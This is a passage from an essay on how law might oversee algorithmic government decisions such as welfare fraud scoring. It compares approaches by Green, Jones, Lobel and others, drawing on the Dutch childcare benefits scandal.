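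The main weakness is that many people never complain. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users said they had not appealed. Some did not know how, and others expected no response. If an agency wrongly refuses payments to 1,000 people, and 200 of them appeal and 120 win, the other 880 still do not get their money. An appeal takes time, confidence and a good command of the language, so people who lack these are probably less likely to appeal.

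Individual claimants also cannot see patterns across cases. A parent in Almere knew that she had lost her allowance, but not that half the parents at her daycare centre had lost theirs, almost all of them of foreign origin. Organisations that dealt with many families noticed the pattern, so the law would need to let such organisations inspect the system and complain on behalf of a group.

Access to a system seems to help people challenge its decisions. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) catalogues 30 disputes over government benefits. Challengers in Idaho and Arkansas got full access to the system and succeeded, while challengers in Indiana got none and lost. The link is not strict, since California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits without giving access, and courts may be more willing to order access when a case is already strong. Governments seldom give outsiders access voluntarily.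 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, asked dozens of cities for access to their systems. Only Rotterdam handed over its welfare risk model, the source code and the training data, and that took months of negotiation.

### Regulate the person and the machine together

In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) draws on Bainbridge's ironies of automation to criticise treating a human as a part that lawmakers can insert or remove. She argues that responding to a problem this way often endangers the value lawmakers wanted to protect, because everyone else changes their behaviour too.

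Red-light cameras are one of her five case studies. Fewer drivers run red lights where there are cameras, but drivers also brake differently at these junctions, and rear-end collisions increase. Another is an 1893 law that made American railways install automatic couplers so that workers no longer had to join wagons by hand. In 1894, one worker in 428 died and one in 33 was injured. After the railways complied, the rates had risen to one in 357 and one in 19. Conditions improved only after lawmakers and companies also dealt with accident reporting, inspections and working practices.

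The railway figures cover every kind of accident, so they cannot show that the couplers made the work more dangerous. Heavier traffic or better reporting could also have raised the figures. The cameras are better evidence for Jones's point, because the law changed how drivers behaved in the situation it was meant to make safer.

Jones wants policy, design and everyday practice to develop together, which she calls a "policy knot". She proposes seven principles for automation:

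1. an informed assessment of the risks
2. transparent processes
3. ways to detect and correct errors
4. attention to sensitive situations
5. tests for diversity and discrimination
6. comparisons of how tasks could be divided between people and machines
7. an inventory of what is predictable and what is not

A regulator who followed them would have examined how the Dutch model and its reviewers influenced each other. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents both make mistakes in 5 per cent of applications. If officials check 400 applications from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find 20 mistakes in the first and five in the second. A model that learns from the number of mistakes found will treat the first group as four times as risky and send officials even more of its applications. This loop could continue even if each reviewer judged every file correctly. To notice it, someone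 would have to compare the number of mistakes with the number of checks.

Jones does not offer specific regulations, and her principles do not specify who applies them or what happens if an agency ignores them. The principles are most useful as a list of what an agency's justification under Green's proposal should cover.

### Take the human out

The law could also remove the overseer. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that people should have a right to demand AI, and organisations a duty to use it, where it performs better than humans. She complains that lawmakers compare AI with perfection instead of with the people who would otherwise decide. She wants them to compare AI and humans on performance, access, opacity, how easily anyone can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability.

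Aviation already has such a rule. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Lobel also supports automatically clearing the criminal records of people who are entitled to it, since many never apply. This addresses the main weakness of contestability, because people who would not have filed a form still benefit.

Some of her evidence is weaker. She cites a US road safety agency's figure that 94 per cent of serious crashes are due to human error, but that figure does not show how many of those crashes software would prevent or how many new ones it would cause. Whether software "performs better" also depends on the aim. Suppose software finds 80 out of 100 fraudsters and wrongly accuses 300 parents, while staff find 50 and wrongly accuse 100. A finance minister and a parents' association would disagree about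 which is better, and testing could not settle the disagreement.

When an agency fully automates its decisions, no caseworker answers for a refusal, but the law can hold the agency's management accountable instead. This may even make responsibility clearer, so accountability is a weaker objection to full automation than it seems. Michigan's MIDAS system still shows the risk of full automation, since most of its automatic fraud accusations were wrong.

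Dignity is a stronger objection to automated decisions when the decision is an accusation. Someone accused of fraud by the state has good reason to want a person to hear her before the state takes her money, even if software is more accurate on average. The objection is weak when software grants a benefit or clears a record. A law could therefore allow automatic decisions in a claimant's favour and require people to decide the rest.

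*AllotNet*, a 2026 paper on humanitarian aid, adopts a rule of this kind for its own software, which may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The Dutch affair shows the limits of that rule. The tax authority's model also built a queue for human review, but the way it selected people for the queue was part of the discrimination, and the reviewers did not correct this.

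Green and Lobel disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Like Lobel, Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide alone, or nearly alone, where little discretion is needed, and warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. They differ mainly on the default. Green would leave the decision to people until an agency proves its case for using an algorithm, while Lobel thinks that delay has downsides lawmakers ignore.

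### Do not use the system

Green recommends that an agency improve any algorithm it does not trust without frequent human overrides, and stop using it if that fails. The same reasoning supports a general rule against using a high-stakes system until the agency has shown that someone can control it.

Courts have occasionally had this effect. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how Dutch civil rights organisations sued the state over SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud, and how a court halted it in 2020 because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. But a court can act only after somebody sues, usually when the system is already in use. The AI Act prohibits some practices in advance, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it allows agencies to use benefits software under the conditions for high-risk systems.

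Refusing a system does not by itself protect anyone, since Dutch tax officials also discriminated without an algorithm. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation into a fraud blacklist found that staff had instructions to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of risk. Without the model, the same staff would have chosen whom to investigate. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the existing process. A tax authority could, for example, check applications at random, which would catch fewer mistakes per check but would not single out any group.

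Agencies may also return to old practices after a scandal. In its annual report for 2023, the Dutch data protection authority said that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (DutchNews, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

### The same scoring system under each approach

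Suppose a tax authority wants to introduce a similar fraud score today. The approaches would lead to roughly these duties:

| Approach | Before launch | In use | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Publish evidence on the score and its reviewers; win approval | Track overrides, including by nationality | Management answers for adopting the system |
| Laux | Test reviewers; appoint auditors for fixed terms | Several people decide on each accusation | Independent appeal; publish the findings |
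| Almada | Involve parents in the design | Give reasons and time to reply before stopping payments | Correct the case and look for others like it |
| Jones | Test the model and reviewers together | Check how reviewers' findings change later scores | Fix the process, not only the person or the software |
| Lobel | Compare the software with staff | Automate only what the software does better | Trace the fault and correct it for everyone |
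| Non-use | Refuse unless the agency shows adequate control | Suspend if new evidence undermines that showing | Switch the system off and reopen past cases |

Green's approach would have had the best chance of preventing the Dutch affair, because the reviewers' lack of information was visible before any parent lost money. Almada's would probably have limited the damage soonest, because parents would have been given a reason they could respond to. The model might have passed Lobel's comparison if the tax authority had measured only the amount of fraud found.

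All of them would have been vulnerable to false information. A tax authority that denied to its regulator that it recorded second nationality could also have left that fact out of a report to parliament. A duty to publish a justification therefore needs someone with the power to inspect the data, and penalties for omitting information.

### Can a committee rubber-stamp too?

Moving the decision to an institution does not guarantee that anyone examines it. A city council with 40 systems to approve in a three-hour meeting has four and a half minutes for each, which is not much better than the recruiter's two minutes for a ranking. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that an institution whose structure does not suit the task can fail to oversee even a well-designed system that people fully understand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that institutions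 that review overall performance tend to see harm to individuals late.

The parliamentary committee that examined the Dutch affair in 2020 blamed the tax authority, but also parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld its harsh application for years. Both parliament and the courts had expertise, independence and the power to refuse.

Institutions have advantages over an individual caseworker. A council can postpone a decision until it has the evidence, commission a test or refuse the whole system, while a caseworker has a queue of files and can only change one result at a time. Council members also have to defend their votes in public. But a mistaken approval affects every claimant, not only one as a caseworker's mistake would.

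A council's refusal rate is poor evidence of how well it examines proposals, just as a caseworker's override rate is poor evidence of how well they review decisions. The law could instead require the council to state in advance what would make it refuse a proposal, such as a false accusation rate above 1 per cent or reviewers who miss more than a fifth of planted errors. If an agency's proposal failed that standard, the council could approve it only by openly changing the standard.
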